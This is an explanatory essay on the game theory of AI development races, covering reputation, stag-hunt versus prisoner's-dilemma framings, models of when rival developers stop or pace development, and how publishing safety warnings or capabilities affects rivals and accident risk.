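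A rival may doubt the developer's threat to speed up, because doing so would add to a danger that the developer itself fears. Earlier economists had asked what an incumbent could do in advance, such as building spare capacity, to make fighting its best response once an entrant arrives. Kreps and Wilson argue that in a repeated game, these preparations only need to make a fight possible, and perhaps more likely in the entrant's eyes. A finished model that the developer has withheld is a kind of spare capacity, since it could go on sale within days. But a long record of withholding models also suggests that the developer would rather not release them, so a rival could reasonably conclude that it won't retaliate even though it can.

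### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

If T is not above R, the developer doesn't need a penalty. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, argues that once the chance of catastrophe is high enough, this is true of the choice whether to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

If neither side builds it, nothing changes and both get 0. If anyone builds it, there is a probability *q* that the builder loses control, and both sides then get the catastrophe payoff D, which is negative. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets −W. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. In the notation above,

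- R = 0
- T = (1 − *q*)W − *q*|D|
- P = −*q*|D|
- S = −(1 − *q*)W − *q*|D|

Building is the better reply to a side that builds, since P is above S whenever *q* is below 1. But if the other side abstains, building is better only when (1 − *q*)W is greater than *q*|D|. The game therefore changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when

*q* > W/(W + |D|).

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, *q* has to exceed 50 percent. The threshold falls to 10 percent if the catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 percent or more, and concludes that an agreement not to build is feasible given what the people in charge believe.

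Mutual abstention is feasible but not assured, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium. Putting these payoffs into the formula for μ gives a threshold of (1 − *q*)W/(*q*|D|). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side that puts *q* at 11 percent must be about 90 percent sure that the other will abstain before it abstains too. At 20 percent it must be 44 percent sure, and at 50 percent only 11 percent sure. Just past the crossover, almost any doubt is enough to restart the race. The post treats verification and assurance as the hard part.

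The model of Abraham and colleagues has the same structure. Racing brings a gain *g* whatever the other side does, everyone bears a loss *c* if anyone races, and the threshold for μ is *g*/*c*. People who call the race a prisoner's dilemma and people who call it a stag hunt may therefore disagree only about whether *g* or *c* is larger. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the race between states to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

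One of several objections in the post's comments was that the value of winning might equal or exceed the harm of a catastrophe, because the winner could use the resources of the universe for its own ends. That would push the crossover to 50 percent or higher. The commenter first dismissed this objection because real decision-makers don't reason like utilitarians, but then noticed that self-interest leads to the same conclusion, since getting superintelligence soon could let an ageing executive live far longer. The post's author replied that government officials don't take this into account but that heads of AI companies might.

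Another objection was that losing to a rival with similar values might not be so terrible. This does not move the crossover, because the payoff from losing is not part of R or T, but it makes the other side's conduct less frightening. If losing is worth 0 instead of −W, the belief needed at *q* = 20 percent falls from 44 to 29 percent. The author also conceded that only the winner's AI is dangerous in the model. If the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, abstaining might be better even against a side that builds.

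The assumption that a rival who races suffers the catastrophe itself is the hardest to apply to ordinary releases. It holds for human extinction, but if an undertested model helps criminals break into hospitals, most of the harm falls on other people. The rival counts only the part that reaches it through lawsuits, lost customers or conscience. It could therefore face a stag hunt over superintelligence but a prisoner's dilemma over an ordinary release.

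The fact that developers race doesn't settle the matter, because both games have an equilibrium in which everyone races. It also doesn't prove that racing benefits them. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares developers to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that another will get its horse in first. Even when the catastrophe is bad enough for both firms, timing can spoil an agreement. According to Clark's account in *Import AI 468* (2026), each firm in the *Racing to Ruin* model would prefer to stop after the other.

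### When the rival has a reputation too

A rival that has raced in every earlier round has a reputation of its own. In Kreps and Wilson's game of chicken between two firms that don't know each other's type, the equilibrium determines how quickly a sane firm gives in.

A sane incumbent loses 1 by holding out for one more period and gains *at* if the entrant gives up with *t* periods left. The loss equals the expected gain when the entrant's chance of giving up in that period is 1/(*at*). An entrant that can be deterred loses 1 − *b* by holding out and gains *bt* by winning, so its loss and expected gain are equal when the incumbent's chance of giving up is (1 − *b*)/(*bt*). With *a* = 5, *b* = 0.8 and ten periods left, the chance of giving up is 2 percent for the entrant and 2.5 percent for the incumbent, so each firm takes a loss to continue with very little prospect of winning soon.

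The fight can last for most of the game. Suppose the incumbent starts with the advantage and a reputation of 10 percent. If *b* is one half, any firm that was bluffing has given in by the time a tenth of the game remains. If *b* is 0.8, which makes entry more lucrative, the bluffing can go on until only a ten-thousandth remains.

In such a contest, a single lapse reveals that a firm isn't committed to fighting. A safety delay could therefore damage the developer's position, because a rival watching for signs of weakness might interpret a pause for testing as giving in.

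Kreps and Wilson add that this struggle requires both sides to have a stake in their reputations. They compare it with a game in which the incumbent meets a series of identical entrants that each play only once. The first entrant then has little to gain by pretending to be fearless, and it nearly always stays out if it can be deterred. A sane incumbent will often fight the first few that enter, to deter the rest. A start-up planning a single release is in roughly the first entrant's position. The leading developers expect to compete again at the next release, so each has a reason to look harder to stop than it is.

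### When the entrant can replace the incumbent

Kreps and Wilson's incumbent stays in the market however often it shares it with entrants, but an AI developer may lose its place to a rival with a much better model. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo 2025) studies a chain-store game with no final period in which the incumbent can be forced out permanently. In each period that it survives, the incumbent earns 2 if the entrant stays out, 1 if they share the market and 0 if it fights. It is most likely to survive when the entrant stays out.

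Suppose the incumbent has a 90 percent chance of surviving a quiet period. If nobody ever challenges it, it can expect to earn 18 in total. Suppose also that when an entrant comes in, the incumbent has a 30 percent chance of surviving if it fights and a 10 percent chance if it gives way. If fighting keeps all later entrants out, it is worth 0.3 × 18 = 5.4, even though the incumbent earns nothing now and will probably disappear. Giving way in this and every later period is worth about 0.11. Giving way would be better only if it left the incumbent with a survival chance above about 84 percent.

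The danger of displacement therefore strengthens the motive to fight. Luo proves that when giving way is dangerous enough, a sane incumbent always fights and entrants always stay out. The proof assumes that entrants behave the same way whenever they hold the same beliefs about the incumbent. Without that restriction, there are also equilibria in which a patient incumbent earns almost nothing. In these equilibria, later entrants would reward an incumbent for revealing that it is sane, so it gives way at the start and is most likely displaced before it can collect the reward. A patient incumbent would avoid this outcome in the endless game without displacement.

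A developer facing a stronger rival might improve its chance of survival by cutting prices or releasing a withheld model, but a long round of testing probably lowers that chance. The 18 in the example also depends on later entrants staying away, and a delay for testing gives them no reason to stay away.

### A developer that answers in kind

A sane firm might imitate committed players other than the always-fight type. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) proposed one that suits a safety record better. It plays tit for tat, holding back in the first round and then copying the other side's last move. If the players know each other's types and the number of rounds, racing in every round is the only equilibrium, by the same backward reasoning as in Selten's game. But a little doubt about types can make early cooperation rational,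 according to Andreoni and Miller's summary of the result in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

With the payoffs under which no belief restrained the rival (R = 4, T = 5, P = 2, S = 0), a belief can restrain it if the game lasts two rounds. The rival will race in the second round, since nothing follows it, and a sane developer races in both. Against the reciprocating type, the rival gets 4 + 5 = 9 if it holds back first and 5 + 2 = 7 if it races twice. Against the sane type, it gets 0 + 2 = 2 if it holds back first and 2 + 2 = 4 if it races twice. Holding back first therefore gains the rival 2 against the reciprocating type and loses it 2 against the sane type, so the rival holds back if it thinks the reciprocating type is more likely than not.

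With three rounds, a 40 percent chance is enough. A sane developer can now gain by passing for the reciprocating type, so it sometimes holds back in the first round. That makes it safer for the rival to hold back too.

A reciprocating developer reassures a rival that holds back and deters one that races. A developer that always holds back can't deter racing, because with these payoffs the rival would race in every round and collect 5 each time. To be seen as the reciprocating type, a developer has to be willing to race in reply and to stop again when the rival does. It could announce this in a policy that makes its restraint depend on what rivals do. Its past conduct is little evidence of its type if all its delays came while its rivals were also holding back, because both types would have produced the same record.

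## Theory: holding back when a rival may never stop

A developer that will hold back if its rival does can influence that rival only if the rival believes this. Fudenberg and Koh model doubts about a rival's willingness to stop in *Racing to Ruin*. Each of two firms wants to stop if the other does, but suspects that the other may be a never-stop type, which keeps racing whatever its rival does.

This "crazy" type comes from Kreps and Wilson's entry game, where a sane incumbent profits from the suspicion that it is crazy. In the AI race, a sane developer instead profits when its rival thinks it is sane, because the rival is then more willing to stop.

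### Two sane firms that see each other's moves

Both firms start level and advance at the same speed until they stop. Stopping is final because, by assumption, rebuilding teams and infrastructure would be too expensive. A firm that has stopped keeps selling the technology it has, but earns less as its rival pulls ahead. A disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, depends on how advanced the leading firm is and drops to zero once both firms have stopped.

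Assume first that both firms are sane, that each knows this about the other, and that each sees immediately when the other stops. Once its rival has stopped, a firm continues only while the rate at which further development would raise its own profits is higher than the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm goes past the point where these two rates would be equal if the firms were level with each other. If one firm stops there, the other sees it and gains nothing by continuing, so either firm can end the race by stopping. They also prove that the leading firm goes at least as far as it would if its rival had never started.

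In one of their examples, two firms compete for shares of a growing market. When they are level, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, so it reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 units of time. In one equilibrium both firms stop at that point, but there is a 78 percent chance that the disaster has already struck. If the firms always split the market evenly, so that neither could take customers by getting ahead, both would stop after about 1.0 units, with a 22 percent chance of disaster. Both firms stop when they have complete trust and perfect information, but competition can make them stop very late.

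### When news of a stop travels slowly

Developers cannot see directly whether a rival has stopped a training programme. In the next version of the model, news of a stop arrives after a random delay that averages 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. Stopping first is risky because, until the news arrives, the rival keeps reducing the stopped firm's profits and the disaster can still happen.

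Fudenberg and Koh calculate the values in a simpler case with constant rates. A firm's own development raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's development lowers them at rate β. The hazard is λ while either firm is developing, and firms discount the future at rate r. Because λ exceeds α, a sane firm that knows its rival has stopped wants to stop immediately.

They illustrate this with r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. These numbers are not estimates of real risks. If a unit of time is a year, disaster strikes after an average of one year of racing. The paper also assumes that r is larger than α − β, which these numbers violate, but every value below is finite without that assumption. The table gives the value of each course of events in years of current profit, with a detection rate of 0.5, or an average delay of two years.

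| Course of events | Symbol | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | V(both) | 1/r | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | V(race) | 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| The firm stops, its rival never does | V(alone) | 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.74 |
| The firm stops, its rival follows on hearing the news | V(first) | (1 + ω/r)/(ω + r + λ + β) | 3.24 |
| The rival stops, the firm follows on hearing the news | V(wait) | (1 + ω/r)/(ω + r + λ − α) | 5.45 |

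In the second and third rows, the denominator adds what shrinks the firm's expected profits and subtracts what makes them grow. When both firms race, it adds discounting, the hazard and the rival's progress and subtracts the firm's own progress, which gives 1/0.85. A firm that stops alone has no growth of its own to subtract, so it gets 1/1.35. In the last two rows, the firm also reaches safety, which is worth 1/r, with chance ω per unit of time. This adds ω/r to the numerator and ω to the denominator.

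Stopping first is worth nearly three times as much as racing if the rival is sure to follow. This is true even though, with a two-year delay, disaster strikes before the news arrives in two cases out of three. A one-in-three chance of safety is still much better than racing until disaster. If both firms know that the other is sane, stopping first beats racing whenever

ω > rα/(λ − α + β).

With these numbers, the limit is 1/15, so the average delay can be as long as 15 years. If news takes longer than that on average, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever, though there are others in which they stop. Doubling the hazard raises the longest tolerable delay to 35 years, so a more dangerous technology makes stopping easier.

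When news is faster than the limit, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still rather stop second, so they may hold out against each other in a war of attrition. This war is short if news is fast, because the firm that stops second benefits only until it hears that its rival has stopped. When ω is large, that benefit is about 7.5/ω. Racing together for a year lowers each firm's payoff by about 7.5, so neither would hold out much longer than the average delay in news.

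### A rival that may be crazy

Now suppose that each firm is sane with probability *p* and a never-stop type otherwise. Fudenberg and Koh called this probability "trust" in July 2026 and "perceived rationality" in the August version. In entry-game terms, it is a firm's reputation for being sane.

A firm that is certain its rival will never stop gets 1.18 by racing and 0.74 by stopping, so it races. A reputation for craziness therefore doesn't deter anyone here, though it can deter an entrant, which does better by staying out if a fight is certain.

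A sane firm might stop in two different situations. In one, it goes first and hopes that its rival will follow. Compared with racing, it gains V(first) − V(race), or 2.07, if the rival is sane, and loses V(race) − V(alone), or 0.44, if the rival never stops. Going first is worthwhile if

*p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ (V(race) − V(alone))/(V(first) − V(race)).

The right side is about 0.211, which corresponds to a probability of 17.4 percent.

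In the other situation, sane firms are all expected to stop on a particular date. A firm can stop on that date as well, or it can keep racing until it hears that its rival really did stop. Waiting costs it V(both) − V(wait), or 4.55, if the rival is sane, because it prolongs the danger for both. If the rival never stops, waiting saves it the 0.44 that it would lose by stopping alone. Stopping on the date is therefore worthwhile if

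*p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ (V(race) − V(alone))/(V(both) − V(wait)).

Here the right side is about 0.096, which corresponds to a probability of 8.7 percent. The loss from stopping alone is the same in both conditions, but a sane rival that stops at the same moment ends the danger at once.

The next table compares the firm's options at three different beliefs.

| What a sane rival is doing | What the firm does | *p* = 5% | *p* = 12% | *p* = 25% |
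|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping today | Stops today | 1.20 | 1.85 | 3.06 |
| Stopping today | Waits for confirmation | 1.39 | 1.69 | 2.25 |
| Racing until it hears of a stop | Stops first | 0.87 | 1.04 | 1.37 |
| Racing until it hears of a stop | Keeps racing | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

At 5 percent, the firm keeps racing in both situations. Below 8.7 percent, this happens in every equilibrium. Neither firm stops without news of a stop, so no such news arrives, and disaster is certain even if both firms are sane.

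At 12 percent, the firm stops if it expects a sane rival to stop today, but it won't stop first. Between 8.7 and 17.4 percent, the game has an equilibrium in which sane firms stop immediately and another in which nobody ever stops. As in the stag hunt of the previous section, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

When *p* is 25 percent, the firm would rather stop first than race forever. The same is true whenever *p* is above 17.4 percent, so above that level there is no equilibrium in which nobody ever stops. Two sane firms can still fail to stop, because each may hold out for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that the probability of this has an upper limit, found by dividing 0.211 by the odds that a rival is sane and squaring the result. The limit is 40 percent when *p* is 25 percent, 4.4 percent when *p* is one half, and about 0.05 percent when *p*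 is 90 percent.

A sane firm can be willing to stop even when its rival is probably crazy, meaning that it will never stop, because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing. Disaster can still be likely. If each firm has a 17.4 percent chance of being sane, both are sane only 3 percent of the time, and one crazy firm is enough to cause the disaster.

The thresholds depend heavily on the hazard. If λ is 0.6 instead of 1, the belief needed for stopping on an agreed date rises from 8.7 to 45 percent, and the belief needed for going first rises from 17.4 to 38 percent. If λ is below α, a firm races even when it knows that its rival has stopped, as in the prisoner's dilemma. With α at 0.5, the hazard must exceed 0.5 for a firm to stop, or about a 39 percent chance of disaster in a year of development. Few ordinary release decisions would meet that condition. The model suits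 a late stage of the race, when developers believe that going on is extremely dangerous, or a market in which further progress adds little to profits.

The argument also depends on the danger ending when development does. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard persist after development stops, at the level it has reached. A firm then has a reason to stop only if further development would raise the hazard. If the hazard were constant, as in the example, stopping would not reduce the risk, so neither firm would stop.

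### How faster news can keep firms racing

If firms can check on each other more quickly, the two thresholds move in opposite directions. Faster news helps a firm that stops first, because its rival follows sooner. But firms also lose less by waiting for confirmation, so they have more reason not to stop on an agreed date.

| Average delay | Belief needed to stop on an agreed date | Belief needed to stop first |
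|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 15 months | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% |

Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm that thinks its rival has about an 8.3 percent chance of being sane. When the average monitoring delay is three years, sane firms can stop together on an agreed date. If a monitoring scheme cuts the delay to one year, each firm would rather wait to see whether the other stops, so the agreement fails. Stopping first is still too risky, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If the scheme cuts the delay to six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. For this firm, delays between seven months and about 2.3 years are harmful.

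With these payoffs, the problem arises only for beliefs between about 6.9 and 11.7 percent. For a firm with more trust than that, going first becomes worthwhile as news gets faster, before the agreed date stops working, so faster news can only help. A firm with less trust would not stop on an agreed date however slow the news was. Even with instant news, a firm needs a belief of at least 4.7 percent for going first to be worthwhile.

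Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes this result about faster detection and still concludes "trust, but verify". He argues that a slowdown would require companies to share information about the state of their AI development, along with tools for verifying it, much as in nuclear arms control. The model mostly supports him, because faster checking does harm only in a narrow range. But it gives a reason to build some trust before introducing a slow verification scheme, or to make the scheme fast from the start.

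### What a safety record could add

A good safety record might raise a rival's belief that a developer is sane. Suppose this belief starts at 5 percent and the average delay is two years. The rival reaches the 8.7 percent threshold if a sane developer is 1.8 times as likely as a never-stop type to produce the record, and the 17.4 percent threshold if it is four times as likely. A rival would need little evidence if the two types behaved very differently.

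Short delays, however, may not help a rival tell these types apart very well. A developer that would never give up the race might still delay a model by six weeks to fix a fault that would embarrass it with customers. The rival needs to know whether the developer would stop for good if the danger were high enough, and a developer can delay many releases briefly without facing that choice.

In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping proves that a firm is sane, because a never-stop type never stops. But a firm can stop only once, so it cannot build a record of repeated restraint. The model assumes the belief *p* that the firms hold at the start. It can therefore show what a good reputation would be worth to a developer, but not how the developer could acquire one.

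The model also gives both firms the same reputation, whereas real developers may have very different records. A firm's condition for stopping first depends only on what it believes about its rival. A developer's good record would therefore make it safer for its rival to stop first, but would give the developer no more reason to trust the rival. The developer might even prefer to wait, knowing that the rival was now willing to stop first. Its reputation would then benefit it by shifting the risk of stopping first onto the rival.

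In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and resume development. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of a firm's top development speed. Disaster is possible only once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research. A firm can race at full speed or pace itself by advancing only as fast as safety research.

If the hazard is a constant λ whenever technology is ahead of safety, firms cannot sustain pacing when λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). Between that limit and (1 − *g*)α, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in all circumstances is not. With α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and safety research moving at half of full speed, the two limits are 0.125 and 0.25. If safety research moves at 80 percent of full speed, they fall to 0.05 and 0.1, so it takes less danger to make firms slow down.

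Past conduct can matter in this model. In the middle range, both firms can keep pacing if each threatens to race forever after any departure, as in Abraham and colleagues' model. But both firms know from the start that the other is sane, so a rival learns nothing about a developer's type from ten years of careful pacing. A single lapse ends the arrangement, however long the good record before it. Neither paper combines repeatable pauses with uncertainty about firms' types, and a theory of reputation built on safety delays would need both.

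In the second paper, rivals see a model's capabilities only when the developer deploys it. During this lag, a developer can race in secret and build a lead before anyone responds. With the same α and β, safety research at half speed and a discount rate of 0.3, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 4.5 years if the hazard is 0.2, but only about 1.2 years if it is 0.15. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, follow their internal research. Shortening the lag never makes pacing harder in this model, because monitoring exposes a firm that has secretly started racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, monitoring instead confirms that a firm has stopped, and the prospect of that confirmation tempts the other firm to wait.

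## Theory: when a safety warning tells rivals how far ahead a developer is

In the models so far, a rival watches a developer to learn whether the developer will fight or stop. When the rival is pursuing the developer, it instead takes a safety warning as a sign of the developer's progress, because advanced AI systems are more likely to have dangerous abilities. Ding works out what happens when the developer knows that its rival will infer this.

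### Who knows what

In this model, a developer has just finished a safety evaluation. It knows whether the evaluation produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, and whether its research has reached a milestone that gives it a valuable lead. Its rival knows neither. The developer can always keep quiet, but it can publish a warning only if it has evidence, because nobody can fake one. Publishing lowers the developer's payoff by an amount between 0 and C, with every amount equally likely, and only the developer knows how much.

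After a warning, defenders protect themselves, for example by patching the vulnerable software. The rival then keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates, perhaps by bringing forward a training run. The warning includes no performance figures, unlike Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. Ding leaves these figures out to isolate what a rival can infer from the warning alone.

Accelerating brings the rival v_H if the developer is advanced and v_L if it isn't. Ding assumes that v_H is larger, because an advanced developer is about to win a market that the rival could still contest. Accelerating costs the rival c, plus a further h if the danger is real, since rushing then carries more risk. After a warning, the rival accelerates if it thinks the chance that the developer is advanced is above

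u = (c + h − v_L)/(v_H − v_L).

Suppose v_H is 10, v_L is 0, c is 2 and h is 3. Then u is 0.5, so the rival accelerates if it thinks the developer is more likely than not to be advanced.

Let q be the share of advanced developers among those with a dangerous finding. Ding proves that warnings sometimes lead to pursuit if q > u and never do if q ≤ u. If q were 0.6 and developers had to publish every dangerous finding, the rival would gain 0.6 × 10 − 5 = 1 on average by accelerating after each one, so it would always accelerate, even though it fully believed the warning.

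### Why advanced developers keep quiet

Developers in the model choose whether to publish a warning. If the rival accelerates, an advanced developer loses K_H and a less advanced one loses a smaller amount, K_L. Either kind gains b from warning, including the value of the defenders' precautions and any outside reward. If the rival accelerates after a share *x* of warnings, an advanced developer warns only when its publishing cost is below b − K_H*x*, and a less advanced one only when its publishing cost is below b − K_L*x*.

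Suppose K_H is 2, K_L is 1, C is 10 and b is 2. If the rival accelerated after every warning, advanced developers would gain 2 and lose 2, so none of them would pay to publish. All warnings would then come from less advanced developers, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of developer would warn equally often. Advanced developers would then send 60 percent of the warnings, and the rival would want to accelerate. In the only equilibrium, the rival accelerates after some warnings but not all, just as the sane incumbent fights some of the time.

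In this example, the rival accelerates after half of all warnings. Out of 1,000 developers with a dangerous finding, 600 are advanced. An advanced developer warns if it would lose less than 2 − 1 = 1 by publishing, so 10 percent of them, or 60, warn. For the other 400 the limit is 1.5, so 15 percent of them, also 60, warn. A warning is then equally likely to come from either kind, and the rival is indifferent between accelerating and waiting. Given the same evidence of danger, a developer that would lose 1.2 by publishing would warn if it were less advanced and stay silent if it were advanced.

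The general solution is *x* = b/b†, up to a maximum of 1, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

Here b† is 4. The next table shows what happens if the benefit of warning rises from 2 to 3.

| | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers that warn | 10% | 15% |
| Other developers that warn | 15% | 22.5% |
| Warnings per 1,000 dangerous findings | 120 | 180 |
| Share of warnings from advanced developers | 50% | 50% |
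| Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Accelerations per 1,000 dangerous findings | 60 | 135 |

The rival's belief that the sender is advanced stays at 50 percent because the rival changes how often it accelerates. If it still accelerated only half the time at b = 3, 120 advanced developers and 100 others would warn. About 55 percent of warnings would then come from advanced developers, and the rival would want to accelerate after every one. It therefore accelerates more often, until enough advanced developers stop warning to bring their share back to 50 percent. Someone who checked only whether published warnings were accurate and how advanced their senders were would see no change, although accelerations have more than doubled. If the cost of accelerating differs among rivals, the belief rises a little as b rises, but Ding's other results hold.

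When b is no larger than K_L, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns. Developers stay silent because rivals would speed up, taking any warning as proof that the sender is advanced. Ding considers that belief implausible, since less advanced developers lose less when rivals pursue them and so have more reason to warn.

Ding's developer makes this choice only once, so it has no record. But the example suggests what a record of openness would do. Suppose a developer has always published its dangerous findings, whatever its progress, and its rival expects this to continue. The rival then doesn't have to consider whether the developer withholds findings depending on its progress, so after every warning it puts the chance that the developer is advanced at 60 percent and accelerates. Silence would reassure the rival, because it would mean that the evaluation had found nothing dangerous.

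### When warnings make an accident less likely

A warning lowers the risk of an accident if the precautions it prompts reduce that risk more than any acceleration by the rival raises it. In Ding's numerical illustration, the precautions lower the chance of an industry-wide accident by 3 percentage points, and an acceleration after a confirmed danger raises it by 4. A warning therefore reduces risk as long as the rival accelerates less than three quarters of the time. The next table applies these figures to the example above.

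| Benefit of warning (b) | Warnings per 1,000 dangerous findings | Chance of acceleration after each | Change in expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 45 | 19% | −1.0 |
| 1.5 | 90 | 38% | −1.35 |
| 2 | 120 | 50% | −1.2 |
| 3 | 180 | 75% | 0 |
| 4 | 240 | 100% | +2.4 |

Suppose an accident would reduce the developer's payoff by 25. Lowering the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points is then worth 0.75 to the developer, so b is 0.75 if nobody rewards it for warning. Ding proves that unrewarded warnings always reduce the risk of an accident. Publishing has a direct downside for the developer and may lead the rival to pursue it, so without a reward the developer warns only if it expects its own accident risk to fall. Both firms face the same accident in this model, so the overall risk falls too. The proof fails if a warning mainly protects the developer's own users while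 the rival's haste endangers other people.

Some reward for warning can still help, because the developer ignores the harm an accident would do to others and so warns too rarely. In the example, an outside reward of 0.75 brings b to 1.5, where the risk is lowest. Above b = 3, warnings do more harm than good. Ding counts publicity among these rewards, so the guarantee doesn't cover a developer that warns partly to build its safety record. If the market greatly valued such records, it could lead developers to issue warnings that raise the overall risk.

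The developer could also report the danger to defenders confidentially. If all reports were confidential, never leaked, and protected as many people as public warnings, no developer would have to fear pursuit by rivals. At b = 2, 200 of the 1,000 developers would report, and expected accidents would fall by 6 instead of 1.2.

A confidential report would probably reach fewer defenders. Suppose developers can choose between a public warning and a confidential report, and the report lowers the risk by only 2 points, making it worth 0.25 less to the developer. Then 150 developers warn publicly and 30 advanced ones report confidentially. The rival accelerates after one public warning in eight, compared with one in two before, and expected accidents fall by about 4.4. The rival accelerates less often because all advanced developers would report confidentially if public warnings provoked it more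 often than this. Half the public warnings still come from advanced developers, so the rival's belief is again unchanged.

Forcing developers to publish their findings would have the opposite effect. The rival would accelerate after all 1,000 findings. Each time, the acceleration would add 4 percentage points of risk and precautions would remove only 3, so expected accidents would rise by 10. This result depends on the rival being able to read the reports, so it gives no reason to oppose compulsory reports to a regulator that keeps them secret.

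### When a lead looks too large to close

Ding's results reverse if the rival cannot catch up. Accelerating is then wasted effort, so v_H is smaller than v_L. News of progress makes the rival less likely to accelerate, and advanced developers have more reason to publish than less advanced ones. Economists who study patent races also call this deterrence, although the leader makes no threat and the rival slows down because it expects to lose anyway.

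Ding cites two 2026 papers on such announcements. Kocourek and Kováč work out when revealing progress discourages a competitor from continuing its research. Shao, Wu and Zhang study milestones that encourage a competitor by showing that a project is feasible, but also discourage it by showing that the leader is further ahead. In their model, firms disclose when the discouragement is stronger. Neither model includes defenders who benefit from the news, so a firm has no reason to reveal progress that would only encourage its competitor.

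In an earlier model, a competitor's response to its rival's progress depends heavily on its own position. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm's effort is its chance of a breakthrough per unit of time, and the cost of effort rises with its square. The efforts below solve the model's equations when both firms can see each other's progress, the patent is worth 1, effort *e* costs *e*²/2 and the discount rate is 0.1.

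| The firm's own breakthroughs | Its effort if the competitor has none | Its effort if the competitor has one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| One | 0.47 | 0.70 |

When a competitor makes a breakthrough, a firm without one reduces its effort by almost 30 percent, but a firm that already has one increases its effort by nearly half, because it and the competitor are now both one step from the prize.

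Kocourek then lets firms keep their breakthroughs secret or prove them without giving away the technology. Revealing a breakthrough discourages a competitor that is still behind, but makes that competitor work harder once it catches up. Revealing at once is therefore worthwhile only if research is so difficult that catching up will take a long time. Kocourek calculates that firms reveal at once if a firm starting from nothing, with no competitor, would expect to earn less than 26.3 percent of the patent's value, and never reveal if it would expect to earn more than 34.8 percent. Between the two figures, they reveal some of the time, each hoping that the other will go first. No firm reveals a breakthrough after its competitor has done so.

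*Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) used data on individual clinical trials to examine how drug companies respond when a competitor discloses that it has started an early-phase trial in the same field. They seem to invest less if the competitor is strong and more if it is weak. This is direct evidence that disclosing progress can hold competitors back. But a drug patent can shut competitors out for years, while an AI developer's lead may last only until the next release.

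A warning would discourage an AI rival only if the rival believed both that the developer is far ahead and that coming second is worth little. A rival that has a model of about the same strength, or that can sell a later model profitably, is closer to the firm in the bottom row of the table, which speeds up. A very large prize for coming first might make a distant rival give up, but it could also make the leader stay silent. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) finds that excessive rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing their breakthroughs.

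### Publishing capabilities

Developers also reveal their capabilities directly, through benchmark results and demonstrations. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies how this affects risk when two states compete to build a dangerous technology. Each state has a given research capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The rest is its performance in the race. The winner uses the technology, and the more capability it gave up for safety, the lower the chance of a disaster that hurts both states.

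If the states can see each other's capabilities, the danger depends on the gap between those capabilities. If the better performer always wins, the leader sets its safety level, measured from 0 to 1, at the gap divided by η, the share of the prize's value that a state loses if its rival wins safely. When η is 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can be fully safe and still win. A leader with a smaller gap would lose if it were any more careful, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent at a gap of 0.45 and 90 percent at a gap of 0.09.

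Publishing capabilities makes the race safer if it reveals a wide gap and more dangerous if it reveals a narrow one. If states know only their own capabilities, a strong state can be careful because it will probably win anyway. The worst risk then comes from weak states, which cut safety because they expect to be behind.

Which effect is larger on average depends on how decisive a lead is. Emery-Xu and colleagues measure this with a parameter *m*, where a state ahead by *d* in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)). In the case they plot, with η at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, publication makes the race more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. When *m* is lower, luck matters more, so states gain little by cutting safety even if they know they are evenly matched, and publication reduces the overall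 risk.

This result is an average over all the gaps that might exist, before anyone knows the actual one. A developer that already knows its rival is close would be publishing in the dangerous case. Hostility can also change the effect of a wide gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model by Stafford and co-authors, a wider gap increased risk when the two sides were bitter enemies and reduced it when they were not. In the related *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind and is either weak or only moderately hostile leaves the risky technology alone until it catches up.

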